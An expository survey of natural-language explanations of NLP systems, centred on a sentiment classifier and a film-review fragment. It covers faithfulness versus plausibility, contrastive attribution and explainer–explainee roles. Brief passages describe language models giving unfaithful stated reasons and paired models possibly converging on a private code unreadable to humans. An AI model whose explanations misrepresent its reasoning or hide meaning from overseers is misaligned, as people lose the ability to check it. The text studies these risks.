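# Natural-language explanations of NLP systems and the roles of explainer and explainee

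## The four terms of an explanation and a running example

A natural-language explanation of an NLP system is an account, in ordinary sentences, of why the system behaved as it did. Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software for tasks involving human language. An NLP system takes in text and produces an output, such as a label for a film review or a translation. People want such outputs explained for practical reasons. Zhong notes in *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, that someone whose loan application an automated system has rejected will ask why, whether the decision was fair, and what would change it.

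The engineers who built the system usually cannot look the answer up. A modern NLP system computes its output with parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Current language models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of them, according to the field's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Reading them one by one would tell a person very little, so a person or program has to work out what mattered and put it into words.

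### What goes in, what comes out, and what lies between

A classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a review positive or negative, usually with a probability. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To produce text, software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots are large language models (LLMs) with further training on instructions and suitable responses.

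A language model can also be used as a classifier, and Jurafsky and Martin describe how to do this for sentiment. The model receives the text "The sentiment of the sentence", then the sentence, then "is:", and the label is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the next word. A person can then ask the language model in plain English why it gave that label, and it will write a reply, but a plain classifier outputs only labels, so an explanation in sentences has to come from somewhere else.

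Both kinds of system first cut the text into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. English tokens mostly match English words, but one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a twelve-word German title, comes to 27 tokens.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns tokens into output through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, usually called an *activation*. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this list as a running sum that each layer adds to and passes upward. Some of what a layer adds comes from the token's own list. The rest comes from other tokens' lists through a component called attention, so the numbers for "comedy" can depend on the word "unpredictable" in front of it. The model computes new activations for every text, using parameters that stay fixed after training. An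 explanation of a particular output may therefore draw on the input, the activations or both.

### The review fragment

The running example in the following sections is a phrase from a film review, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". It comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which researchers use to train and test sentiment classifiers. According to Potts's *Supervised sentiment analysis*, the treebank has 10,662 sentences, all from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Crowd workers labelled them by moving a slider to show how favourable each text was.

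*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, uses the fragment as an illustration. It splits the fragment into eight tokens, counting "'s" as one, and describes a hypothetical classifier that gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.91. The human label is also positive, so the classifier is right.

The classifier is not always right. In the survey's third example, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the human label is negative, but the classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18 and so picks "positive". Anyone who asks "why positive?" here wants to know something about the classifier, and a reply that listed the merits of the drama would answer a different question. The same is true of the comedy, but it is easy to miss there because a good reason for a person to call the fragment positive sounds just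 like a reason why the classifier did.

### Explanandum, explanans, explainer, explainee

Two of the four terms come from the philosophy of science. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defines the explanandum as "the sentence describing the phenomenon to be explained (not that phenomenon itself)" and the explanans as "the class of those sentences which are adduced to account for the phenomenon". Hempel and Oppenheim took both words from the Latin *explanare*. They chose them over the more familiar "explicandum" and "explicans", which they reserved for explaining what a term means.

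One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the column drops for a moment and then rises. The explanandum is a sentence reporting this. The explanans consists of facts about the thermometer (a glass tube with mercury in it, now in hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat. The glass warms and widens first, so the mercury drops. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did, so the column rises. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the explanandum follow logically from the explanans and that every sentence in the explanans be true.

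Usage has loosened since. By 1962, in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel was using "explanandum" for either the statement or the phenomenon. In explainable AI, the research area that covers explanations of all AI systems, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanandum" for a model or its decision and "explanans" for whatever information an explanation method outputs. That information can be a coloured heatmap, which contains no laws and logically entails nothing. There is no agreement on what an explanans has to achieve instead, but the two words still distinguish what needs explaining from what is offered as its explanation.

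This picture doesn't include people, since a set of sentences can entail another sentence whether or not anyone utters it. Miller (2017) adds people in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. He describes explanation as two processes and a product. In the first process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them, and this selection is the product. In the second, which is social, an explainer passes knowledge to an explainee. The explainer is the agent that explains a decision, which may be its own or another agent's. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation, though some research uses another model instead.

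The explainer need not be the system whose behaviour is being explained (the target system, from here on). *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives an example in which a separate phone app explains a smart coffee machine's behaviour to its owner. The paper also notes that consumers, maintenance workers and software developers would each need explanations fitted to what they already know.

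The same is true of a sentiment classifier. Suppose a film site runs one on its reviews. A visitor sees the fragment tagged "positive" and asks why. Some weeks later, the classifier's developer hears that it also labels car reviews positive when they mention unpredictable brakes, and starts asking questions too.

| | The visitor asks | The developer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | The classifier labelled this fragment positive | The classifier treats "unpredictable" as praise, whatever the text is about |
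| Explanans | One sentence naming the word that counted most | Scores for that word across several hundred reviews, with a note on the pattern |
| Explainer | A program on the site that turns scores into sentences | A colleague who ran the analysis |
| Explainee | The visitor | The developer |

All four entries change, while the target system stays the same. The change in the first row fits the findings of *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), which examines who needs which explanations of NLP systems. End-users care about the single decision that affects them. Developers investigating one odd case may also want an explanation of a single decision, but those who want to repair the system often need to know how it behaves in general or what a particular layer does.

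Even if the developer asked the visitor's question about the same fragment, the explanans would probably be different. A score for every token is convenient for someone debugging a classifier, but Calderon and Reichart warn that such scores can overwhelm an end-user, more so as the text gets longer.

Even with one explanandum and one explainee, several explanantia (the plural of explanans) are possible. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022), a proposal for conversational programs that stand between a model and its users, gives sample answers about this fragment. When the user asks which tokens matter most, the answer is "best" and "unpredictable". When the user asks what would change the prediction, the answer is that replacing "best" with "finest" turns the label negative. Another answer points to a similar review in the training data, "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious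 comedy". These answers are illustrations, not measurements, but they could all be true of one classifier at once.

### Extracting an insight and communicating it

One simple way for the program on the film site to find out that "best" counted most is to delete each token in turn, run the classifier again and record how far the probability of "positive" falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that it falls from 0.91 to 0.58 without "best" and to 0.83 without "unpredictable", and that deleting any other token moves it by 0.02 at most. The program now has eight numbers but has not yet shown the visitor anything.

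Calderon and Reichart's main distinction is between *extracting* an insight into the system and *communicating* it. Here, extracting means getting the numbers, and communicating means telling someone what they amount to in terms that person can follow. An explanation needs both. Their example is SHAP, a widely used method that scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Computing SHAP values is only extraction. An explanation also requires a chart of the values and guidance on how to read it. Miller similarly separates attribution from explanation. Identifying causes is one part of explaining, and the explainer must still select among them and present the selection to someone. According to Calderon and Reichart, most NLP research concerns extraction.

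When communicating the results, the explainer chooses which ones to report and how to word them. "The label rests mostly on the word 'best'" leaves out seven of the eight results and replaces a drop of 0.33 with "mostly". "The classifier recognised that the critic loved the film" starts from the same eight numbers but claims far more than they support. Mistakes can therefore enter through the measurement or through the sentence that reports it.

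The explainee can introduce further error. In Zhong's scheme, an analyst interprets the evidence and gives an account of it to a recipient, who has different background knowledge and may not understand the account as the analyst intended. A visitor who learns that the label depends on "best" might conclude that any review containing "best" gets a positive label, though nobody said so and deletions in a single fragment cannot show it.

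When a language model writes out reasons for its own answer, it combines the two steps. It produces the sentences directly, without an intermediate list of numbers to check them against.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. These definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), and most later work has adopted them.

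A hypothetical classifier was trained on data that included many lists of the year's top films, nearly all of them favourable, so it learned to treat the word "year" as a sign of praise. It labels a fragment positive, and deleting "year" from the fragment flips the label, while deleting "best" has no effect. The explanation "The classifier labelled the fragment positive because of the word 'best'" is plausible, since almost anyone would accept it, but it is unfaithful to how this classifier works. Replacing "best" with "year" in the explanation would make it faithful, but most readers would take it for a mistake.

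The original sentence became unfaithful because the classifier changed. Its wording and appeal stayed the same, so even careful reading could not have exposed the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to assess faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. A visitor who is surprised to read that the label came from "year" cannot tell whether the classifier is odd or the explanation is wrong, an ambiguity that Dembinsky and colleagues describe for explanations in general. Visitors who guess wrong will either distrust a sound classifier or go on trusting a flawed one.

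Plausible but unfaithful explanations are the more worrying kind, because they give readers no reason to check them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Some methods make this problem likely. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what people would say, and that training doesn't tie its output to the model it is supposed to explain.

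The opposite failure also has an extreme form. Some recent systems translate a model's activations into text, then check the text by having a second model rebuild the activations from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two models could in principle use a private code in which ordinary words have different meanings. The second model could then rebuild the activations perfectly from text that no human could understand.

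Most real cases fall somewhere between faithful and unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it always leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. In the invented deletion figures, "best" matters more than any other word, but deleting it still leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.58, so the label stays the same. "Because of the word 'best'" is therefore a fairly good explanation of why the classifier was so confident, but a much weaker one of why it chose positive over negative. Deletion is also only one proxy for the model's decision process, which researchers can't observe directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the verdict on faithfulness can depend on which proxy they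 choose.

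## Which behaviour is explained, and what counts as an explanation of it

A request to explain a classifier is ambiguous, because a classifier does many things between receiving a text and giving a label. Calderon and Reichart make the request precise with two definitions. A state is any form the data takes as it passes through an NLP system, such as the raw text, the tokens, the activations at some layer, or the output. A mechanism is the process that relates two states. For example, the whole classifier is the mechanism between text and label, and the fourth layer is the mechanism between the activations of layer three and those of layer four. Someone has to choose the two states to specify which mechanism is to be explained.

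### Four kinds of mechanism

Most explanations concern the step from *input to output*. They relate the words of the review to its label, as the program on the film site does when it deletes "best" and measures the drop in the probability of "positive".

An explanation can also go from *concept to output*. A concept is something the text conveys, such as its tone, topic or the gender of its writer. To measure a concept's effect, a researcher rewrites the text so that only the concept changes, then compares the two outputs. Replacing "comedy" with "thriller" in the review fragment changes the genre but keeps the praise, so any difference in the probability comes from the genre. Concepts suit long texts, where a reader would otherwise have to read hundreds of word scores.

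Explanations from *input to internal state* describe what information the activations contain. The usual technique is probing, in which researchers train a small second classifier to predict a property of the text from the target system's activations. If a probe could tell film reviews from car reviews using only the layer-six activations of a sentiment classifier, that would show that layer six contains information about the topic, but not that the sentiment classifier uses it.

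The last kind runs from one *internal state to another*. Here researchers want to know what a component does with the numbers it receives. They might find that one part of the attention mechanism carries information from "unpredictable" to "comedy". Developers can put such findings to practical use. Calderon and Reichart, for example, cite work that located the neurons (single computing units) involved in particular facts and modified them to change what the model stated.

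Research on interpreting NLP systems covers some kinds of explanation far more than others. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify 2,009 papers on the subject, and most of its annotations matched a manual check of 100 papers. About two-thirds of the recent papers within NLP explain the step from input to output, and only 2% work with concepts. Papers on internal components are five times as common within NLP as outside it.

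### Single cases, tendencies and uncertainty

An explanation of any of these mechanisms can cover one text (a local explanation) or all the texts a system is likely to process (a global one). Researchers often build global explanations by averaging local results, for instance a concept's effect across a whole dataset. But an average can mislead because opposite effects cancel out. If "unpredictable" raised the probability of "positive" by 0.08 in half of the reviews and lowered it by 0.08 in the other half, its average effect would be zero, even though it changed the probability in every review.

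The explanandum need not be the label at all. It can be how unsure the system was. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, measure this as entropy, which is computed from the probabilities P(y) of the possible labels:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1. The prediction for the comedy fragment, 0.91 positive, has an entropy of 0.44. The prediction for the "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which the classifier wrongly called positive with a probability of 0.82, has an entropy of 0.68.

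Sun and colleagues work with claims that a model must check against two or three pieces of evidence. They object that a statement such as "I am 73% confident" doesn't identify the conflict in the evidence that caused the uncertainty, so a fact-checker doesn't know what to look into. The drama fragment contains a similar conflict on a smaller scale. "Handsome" may be enough to explain the label, but explaining the doubt would probably require "unfulfilling" as well. A language model's uncertainty also changes as it writes out a long chain of reasoning, and *U-Space* (2026) tracks it token by token to find where it arises.

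### Deduction and its counterexamples

Once the explanandum is settled, something has to qualify as its explanans. Philosophers call Hempel and Oppenheim's answer, logical deduction from true premises, the deductive-nomological account, after the Greek word for law, because at least one premise must be a general law. Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, set out its form:

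- Conditions: C1, C2, … Ck
- Laws: L1, L2, … Lr
- Therefore: E, the explanandum

A classifier seems an ideal case for explaining an output by deriving it from conditions and laws. The tokens and parameters serve as the conditions, the rules for combining them take the place of laws, and the probability of 0.91 follows by arithmetic. Every step of the derivation would be true, but visitors to the film site could not work through it.

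The deductive account also counts some arguments as explanations when they are not. The length of a flagpole's shadow can be deduced from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. But the pole's height can also be deduced from the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same laws, and no one thinks a pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Hempel held that explanations and predictions share one logical structure. Suppose the film site prints a green thumb beside every review that its classifier labels positive, and beside no others. Anyone who sees the thumb can then deduce the label, but the label explains the thumb and not the reverse.

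The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a different difficulty, which is that a valid deduction from true premises can cite an irrelevant fact. In his example, John Jones is a man who regularly takes birth control pills, no man who does so becomes pregnant, and therefore John Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant. The same problem could arise with the hypothetical classifier that relies on "year" and ignores "best". It might label every fragment containing "the year's best" positive. That rule would be true and the label would follow from it, but "best" would be irrelevant to the label.

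### Causal accounts

Salmon first tried to exclude irrelevant facts with statistics. In a population A, a factor C is relevant to an event B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Among men, taking birth control pills makes no difference to the probability of pregnancy, so the pills are irrelevant. But two things can be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose enthusiastic critics write both "best" and exclamation marks, and the classifier ignores punctuation. Reviews with exclamation marks would still receive the label "positive" more often than others, so the marks would count as relevant under Salmon's test even though they affected no labels.

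He concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, and he distinguished two ways to do this. An *etiological* explanation gives some of what led to the event, as when a doctor attributes a disease to a virus. A *constitutive* explanation describes the underlying mechanism, such as how the virus produces the disease. For the review, "the word 'best' raised the probability from 0.58 to 0.91" is an etiological explanation. A constitutive explanation would trace how successive layers turned that word into a higher probability, which requires access to internal states.

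One common definition of a cause, which Miller traces to Hume, is that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Deleting a word tests this directly. By this definition, "best" did not cause the label in the invented figures, because deleting it doesn't change the label. Miller describes a graded measure by Chockler and Halpern that handles such cases better. If N other changes are needed before C becomes decisive, C has a responsibility of 1/(N + 1) for the outcome. Suppose that deleting both "best" and "unpredictable" lowers the probability to 0.41 and so flips the label. Then "best" needs one other change to become decisive, so its responsibility is 1/2. A word whose deletion flipped the label by itself would have a responsibility of 1.

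Valentino and Freitas sort the philosophical accounts into two conceptions. On the *epistemic* conception, an explanation is an argument from which one can derive the explanandum. On the *ontic* conception, an explanation fits the explanandum into a pattern in the world, for instance by giving its causes. Someone with the epistemic view could accept this explanation of the review's label: "The fragment contains 'best' and no negation, and the classifier labels all such fragments positive." Someone with the ontic view would first want to know whether "best" made any difference. If it did, they could accept "'best' raised the probability by 0.33", even though the label doesn't follow from that sentence alone.

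Defenders of the epistemic view can also respond to the flagpole and pill examples. According to the unificationist account of Friedman and Kitcher, the best explanation derives the most phenomena from the fewest premises. Irrelevant premises therefore count against an argument, and arguments from effect to cause tend to cover fewer phenomena. This account favours global explanations. "The classifier treats 'unpredictable' as praise, whatever the text is about" covers both the comedy and the car with the unpredictable brakes. With two separate lists of word scores, the developer would have to notice the connection.

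Valentino and Freitas regard causes and unification as complementary, and they looked for both in human-written explanations. In a sample of 50 answers to "why" questions from a biology textbook, 75% described a process or mechanism and 71% a direct causal interaction. Definitions appeared in 73%, although the philosophical accounts barely cover them. Only 8% mentioned probabilities or statistical relevance. Textbook biology is quite different from software, but the sample suggests that readers are used to explanations that give causes and the background needed to understand them.

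### Why this output and not another

An explainer who follows the causal accounts has too many causes to report. The causes of the review's label include the words in the review, the classifier's parameters, the reviews in the training data, and the crowd workers who moved the sliders. Miller's literature review offers a way to narrow these down. He reports that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. He calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

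"Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils, or alternatives to what happened. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well. Lipton's rule is that the explainer must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The explainer can leave out causes common to both, so a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one.

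The obvious foil for a sentiment classifier's output is the other label, but people may have different contrasts in mind. Miller lists several, drawn from work by Van Bouwel and Weber. A critic might ask why one review was classified as positive and a similar one as negative, and the answer would be a difference between the texts. If the critic asks why a review is classified as positive now when it was negative last month, the answer is probably an update to the classifier, which word scores could not reveal. Van Bouwel and Weber also hold that some questions have no foil, particularly those asked out of curiosity, so whether every explanation is contrastive remains disputed.

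Foils matter more for language models, which choose each token from tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", and the model continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the output, here "from". That word explains why the model chose a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

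Yin and Neubig therefore adapted three attribution methods to compare a target word with a foil. The simplest to state is erasure, which blanks out one input word w at a time. With q as the model's output score for a candidate next word, the contrastive score of w is:

[q(target, full text) − q(target, text without w)] − [q(foil, full text) − q(foil, text without w)]

The first bracket measures how much w supports the target, and the second measures how much it supports the foil. A word that supports both equally scores zero. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, but the highest-scoring words match those in Yin and Neubig's example.

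| Word erased | Fall in score of "barking" | Fall in score of "crying" | Fall in score of "walking" | "barking", not "crying" | "barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | **1.8** |
| dog | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | **2.5** | 0.2 |
| from | **4.0** | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An explanation of why the model predicted "barking" picks out "from" as the most important input word when there is no foil. When the foil, or rejected alternative, is "crying", the most important word is "dog", because dogs bark more than they cry. When the foil is "walking", it is "stop", because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. The explanation changes with the foil even though the model, input and output stay the same.

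There is modest evidence that contrastive scores are better than ordinary ones. Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ on a point of grammar, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", where the word "teenagers" determines which is correct. Contrastive scores identified the determining word more reliably than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. The test rests on the assumption that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to, so it measures plausibility at least as much as faithfulness.

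They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with one kind of ordinary score and 65.6% with its contrastive version. In the half of the cases where GPT-2 had chosen wrongly, they were right only 52.3% of the time even with the contrastive versions, barely better than chance.

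Someone also has to choose the foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines errors by newer models, looks through the model's ten most likely tokens and takes the highest-ranked alternative that would have led to a better continuation. If there isn't one, the researchers look at the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, they pick a word themselves. In the last two cases, the foil may be a word that the model under study ranked very low. The resulting scores explain why the model didn't do what the researchers wanted, which is useful for repairs but less informative about close choices between tokens.

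Language models also give contrastive explanations when asked why they turned down a candidate, typically by naming something the candidate's profile lacks. Lipton's rule suggests testing such an explanation by adding the missing fact and seeing whether the choice changes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) reports that adding the named fact moved choices towards the rejected candidate only slightly more than adding an unrelated sentence of similar length.

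### What selection leaves out

Even with a foil, several causes usually remain, and people mention one or two. In Miller's example, a story a few paragraphs long about a fatal car accident has a causal chain with more than 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to select abnormal causes. For example, they explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals rather than by the oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch.

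Selection also depends on the listener, which is part of what Miller means by calling explanation social. In one experiment he describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a person who already knew about either George's character or the circumstances, and they mostly supplied the information that person lacked. People also find probabilities less satisfying than causes. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too, and the visitor to the film site would learn similarly little from "most reviews containing 'best' are positive".

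These habits make explanations short enough to use, but they can lead an explainer to different causes. People look for abnormal causes, and they also more readily accept explanations that agree with what they already believe. For the classifier that relies on "year", an explainer who follows the first habit will report "year", while one who follows the second will report "best" and mislead the visitor. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be preferable when the aim is to win trust. That is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations, and it would be poor advice when the explainee is trying to decide whether the system deserves trust.

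Leaving out true causes also causes problems, even when everything the explainer says is correct. Miller reports a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the recommender, but took the most effort. Participants liked the sound but incomplete ones least, and asked for more clarification. Kulesza and colleagues advised explainers to be sound and complete without overwhelming people, but Miller notes that the last aim conflicts with the other two.

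A stated foil eases the conflict because the answer then only has to be complete for the question asked. If the visitor asks "why positive rather than negative?", the answer "because of 'best' and 'unpredictable'" is enough without the other six tokens, because deleting both words flips the label.

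## Who explains, and to whom

In the film site examples so far, the explainers have been a program and a colleague, and the explainees have been a visitor and a developer. A person can also explain something to a model, and one model can explain a second model to a third. The table gives an example from the film site for each of six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Explainer | Explainee | Explanandum |
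|---|---|---|---|
| The target system explains itself | The language model that chose the label | The visitor | Its own label |
| An external model explains the target system | A second language model, which receives scores or activations from the classifier | The developer | The classifier's label, or what one of its components does |
| A program stands between system and user | A program that runs tests on the classifier and reports the results | The visitor | Whatever the visitor asks about |
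| A person explains the system | A colleague who ran the analysis | The developer | How the classifier treats "unpredictable" |
| A person explains a label to the system | A crowd worker | The classifier, during training | Why the fragment deserves the label "positive" |
| One model explains the target system to another | An explainer model | A second, simpler classifier | The first classifier's label |

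External explainers can explain classifiers as well as systems that generate text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains one language model to answer questions about a target model's activations, such as which inputs activate a particular direction (a pattern of numbers) at a particular layer. The explainer can also be a copy of the target, and researchers have tested whether that gives it an advantage.

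When a program stands between a system and its user, the explanation can reach people in another place and at another time. Leue and colleagues' definition of explainability allows for this. In their coffee-machine example, Bob gives up after several failed attempts to order at the machine and later gets a notification about it on his phone. The programs in the Mediators proposal stand between system and user in this way. In LLMCheckup, a later chat tool, the target model can also take this position.

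### Language models as explainers

Language models seem to be used more often to explain their own predictions than those of other models. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decisions that people make with the help of LLMs, most often in medicine. They found 17 recurring roles for the LLM, including judge, second opinion, generator of counterarguments and explainer. They divide the explainer role in two. In 19 papers, the LLM explains its own prediction, and in 10, it explains the prediction of an external model. One paper does both.

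In one of the external cases, a program computes SHAP values for another model's predictions, puts them in a table and gives it to an LLM to write up. In one of the self-explaining cases, an LLM classifies a text and gives its reasons. The explainees are human annotators and a second model that checks the reasons.

An LLM that writes up another model's scores also has broad knowledge of the world, and Chappidi and colleagues warn that its text may convey why a feature would plausibly matter rather than how the other model used it. For example, given a score showing that "unpredictable" raised the probability of "positive" by 0.08, the LLM might write that audiences enjoy surprises. That may be true, but the score is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything about audiences.

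Many of the papers in the review neither measured nor discussed faithfulness. The review covers only systems that keep a person involved in the decision. Its papers came from two databases and the references of relevant papers, so its counts describe research rather than commercial use.

### When the system is the explainee

People also explain things to models, in the hope of training them better. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) studies people's answers to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" The label y is the correct one, so the answer is about the task and not about any system's behaviour. For the car review that the classifier got wrong, a crowd worker might write, "Unpredictable brakes are dangerous, so the word is a criticism here."

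Hase and Bansal distinguish three ways to use such a sentence:

- As a *target*, it is something the model learns to write in addition to the label.
- As an *input*, it is something the model reads together with the review.
- As a *prior*, it limits what the model can learn, for instance through a penalty for treating "unpredictable" as praise in car reviews.

Hase and Bansal considered explanations most promising as model inputs. But a person's explanation of a new review usually reveals its label, so the person has already done the model's task. Hase and Bansal therefore built a system that retrieves explanations of earlier cases and uses them as input alongside the new one. On an artificial task designed for the purpose, the system was right more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 65% without explanations, but on three existing datasets the explanations made no difference.

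One possible reason is that the explainee, a large language model, already had the information a person would give it or could infer it from the text. The experiments used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and current models contain far more knowledge.

In the earlier studies that Hase and Bansal cite, using explanations as training targets had not improved task performance either, even though the models learned to write coherent explanations. Hase and Bansal call this "surprising and possibly concerning". If learning to explain does not change a model's answers, its fluent explanations are weak evidence about how it reaches them.

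### A communication game

When the explainee is a model, researchers can score an explainer automatically over thousands of texts. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, do this with a game for three players:

- The *classifier* C reads a text x and gives it a label, C(x).
- The *explainer* E receives the text, the label and, optionally, the classifier's internal representations. It sends a message m, which consists of a few words from the text in no particular order.
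- The *layperson* L sees only the message and guesses the classifier's label, L(m).

A round succeeds if the guess matches the classifier's label. Over N texts, the communication success rate is

CSR = (number of texts for which L(m) = C(x)) / N

The layperson can be a person or a model. Treviso and Martins used a very simple model, which adds up a score for each word, because a more powerful one might predict well even from bad messages.

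The five rounds below are invented, apart from the first three fragments and the first two pairs of labels.

| Fragment | Human label | Classifier's label | Message | Layperson's guess | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the year's best and most unpredictable comedy | positive | positive | best, unpredictable | positive | yes |
| handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama | negative | positive | handsome, drama | positive | yes |
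| a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy | positive | positive | delightfully, hilarious | positive | yes |
| not the worst film of the summer | positive | positive | not, worst | negative | no |
| slow, clumsy and far too long | negative | negative | slow, clumsy | negative | yes |

The layperson agrees with the classifier on four of the five fragments, so the CSR is 0.8. It agrees with the human labels on only three, but this doesn't count against the explainer. The layperson and the classifier are both wrong about the drama, but the round succeeds because the message conveyed the classifier's prediction. If the explainer had sent "unfulfilling" instead, the layperson would probably have guessed "negative", which matches the human label, and the round would have failed. The round with "not the worst film" fails because the layperson scores each word separately and misses that "not"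 reverses "worst".

Treviso and Martins played the game with a classifier trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the comedy fragment. When the messages were five random words, the machine layperson matched the classifier 69% of the time. This rose to 79% when the words were chosen by gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's numbers), 80% with a form of erasure, and 84% with the classifier's own attention weights. On IMDB film reviews, success rose at first and then fell as the messages grew longer, and a message containing the whole text gives the layperson no information about the classifier.

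They also had people play the layperson. For each of 200 IMDB reviews, two annotators saw a shuffled cloud of words from the review and guessed its label. Their guesses matched the classifier's prediction 89% of the time when either attention or erasure selected the words, and 74% of the time when gradients did.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a machine layperson together. To keep the pair from settling on a code, such as "the" for positive and "of" for negative, they banned common function words from the messages and hid the classifier's label from the explainer for part of the training. On the IMDB reviews, people given an average of fewer than three words matched the classifier 97% of the time. In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There, the machine layperson matched the classifier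 in 93.5% of cases, but people did so in only 58%, their worst result with any of the explainers. A success rate therefore depends on both the explainer and the explainee, and a high score with a machine doesn't guarantee one with people.

Treviso and Martins treat the success rate as a criterion of plausibility, and unfaithful messages can score well on it. The hypothetical classifier relies on "year" and ignores "best", yet a human layperson would predict its output correctly nearly every time from the message "best" and would have to guess from "year".

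### What the explainee already believes

A two-word message can work only because the layperson already knows something, for instance that "best" is praise. Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a formal pattern that includes this prior knowledge. It comes from earlier work by Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022). The explainee A has a model of how the system works, M_A, and beliefs about the current situation, B_A. The explainee observes a phenomenon T that doesn't follow from these. An explanation X is what the explainer adds so that it does follow:

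M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". This is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's deduction, except that the explainee already holds some of the premises and the explainer supplies the rest.

Dominik and Drechsler apply the pattern to hardware and software. In one example, a program tries to store a number at memory address 34, and the processor reports an error. The explanation is that the instruction accepts only addresses divisible by four, and 34 is not. The explainer can add that address 24 would have worked, or recommend using only multiples of four.

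The pattern also shows why two people may need different explanations of the same label. Suppose the sentiment classifier simply adds up a score for each word and chooses "positive" if the total is above zero. In "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", "handsome" scores 2.0, "unfulfilling" scores −0.5 and the other words score zero. The total is 1.5, so the label is "positive". (The usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−1.5), gives 0.82, as in the original example.)

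The visitor knows that the classifier adds up scores but doesn't know what they are. An explanation for the visitor is "'Handsome' counts 2.0 in favour, 'unfulfilling' counts 0.5 against, and the other words count zero", from which the visitor can work out the label.

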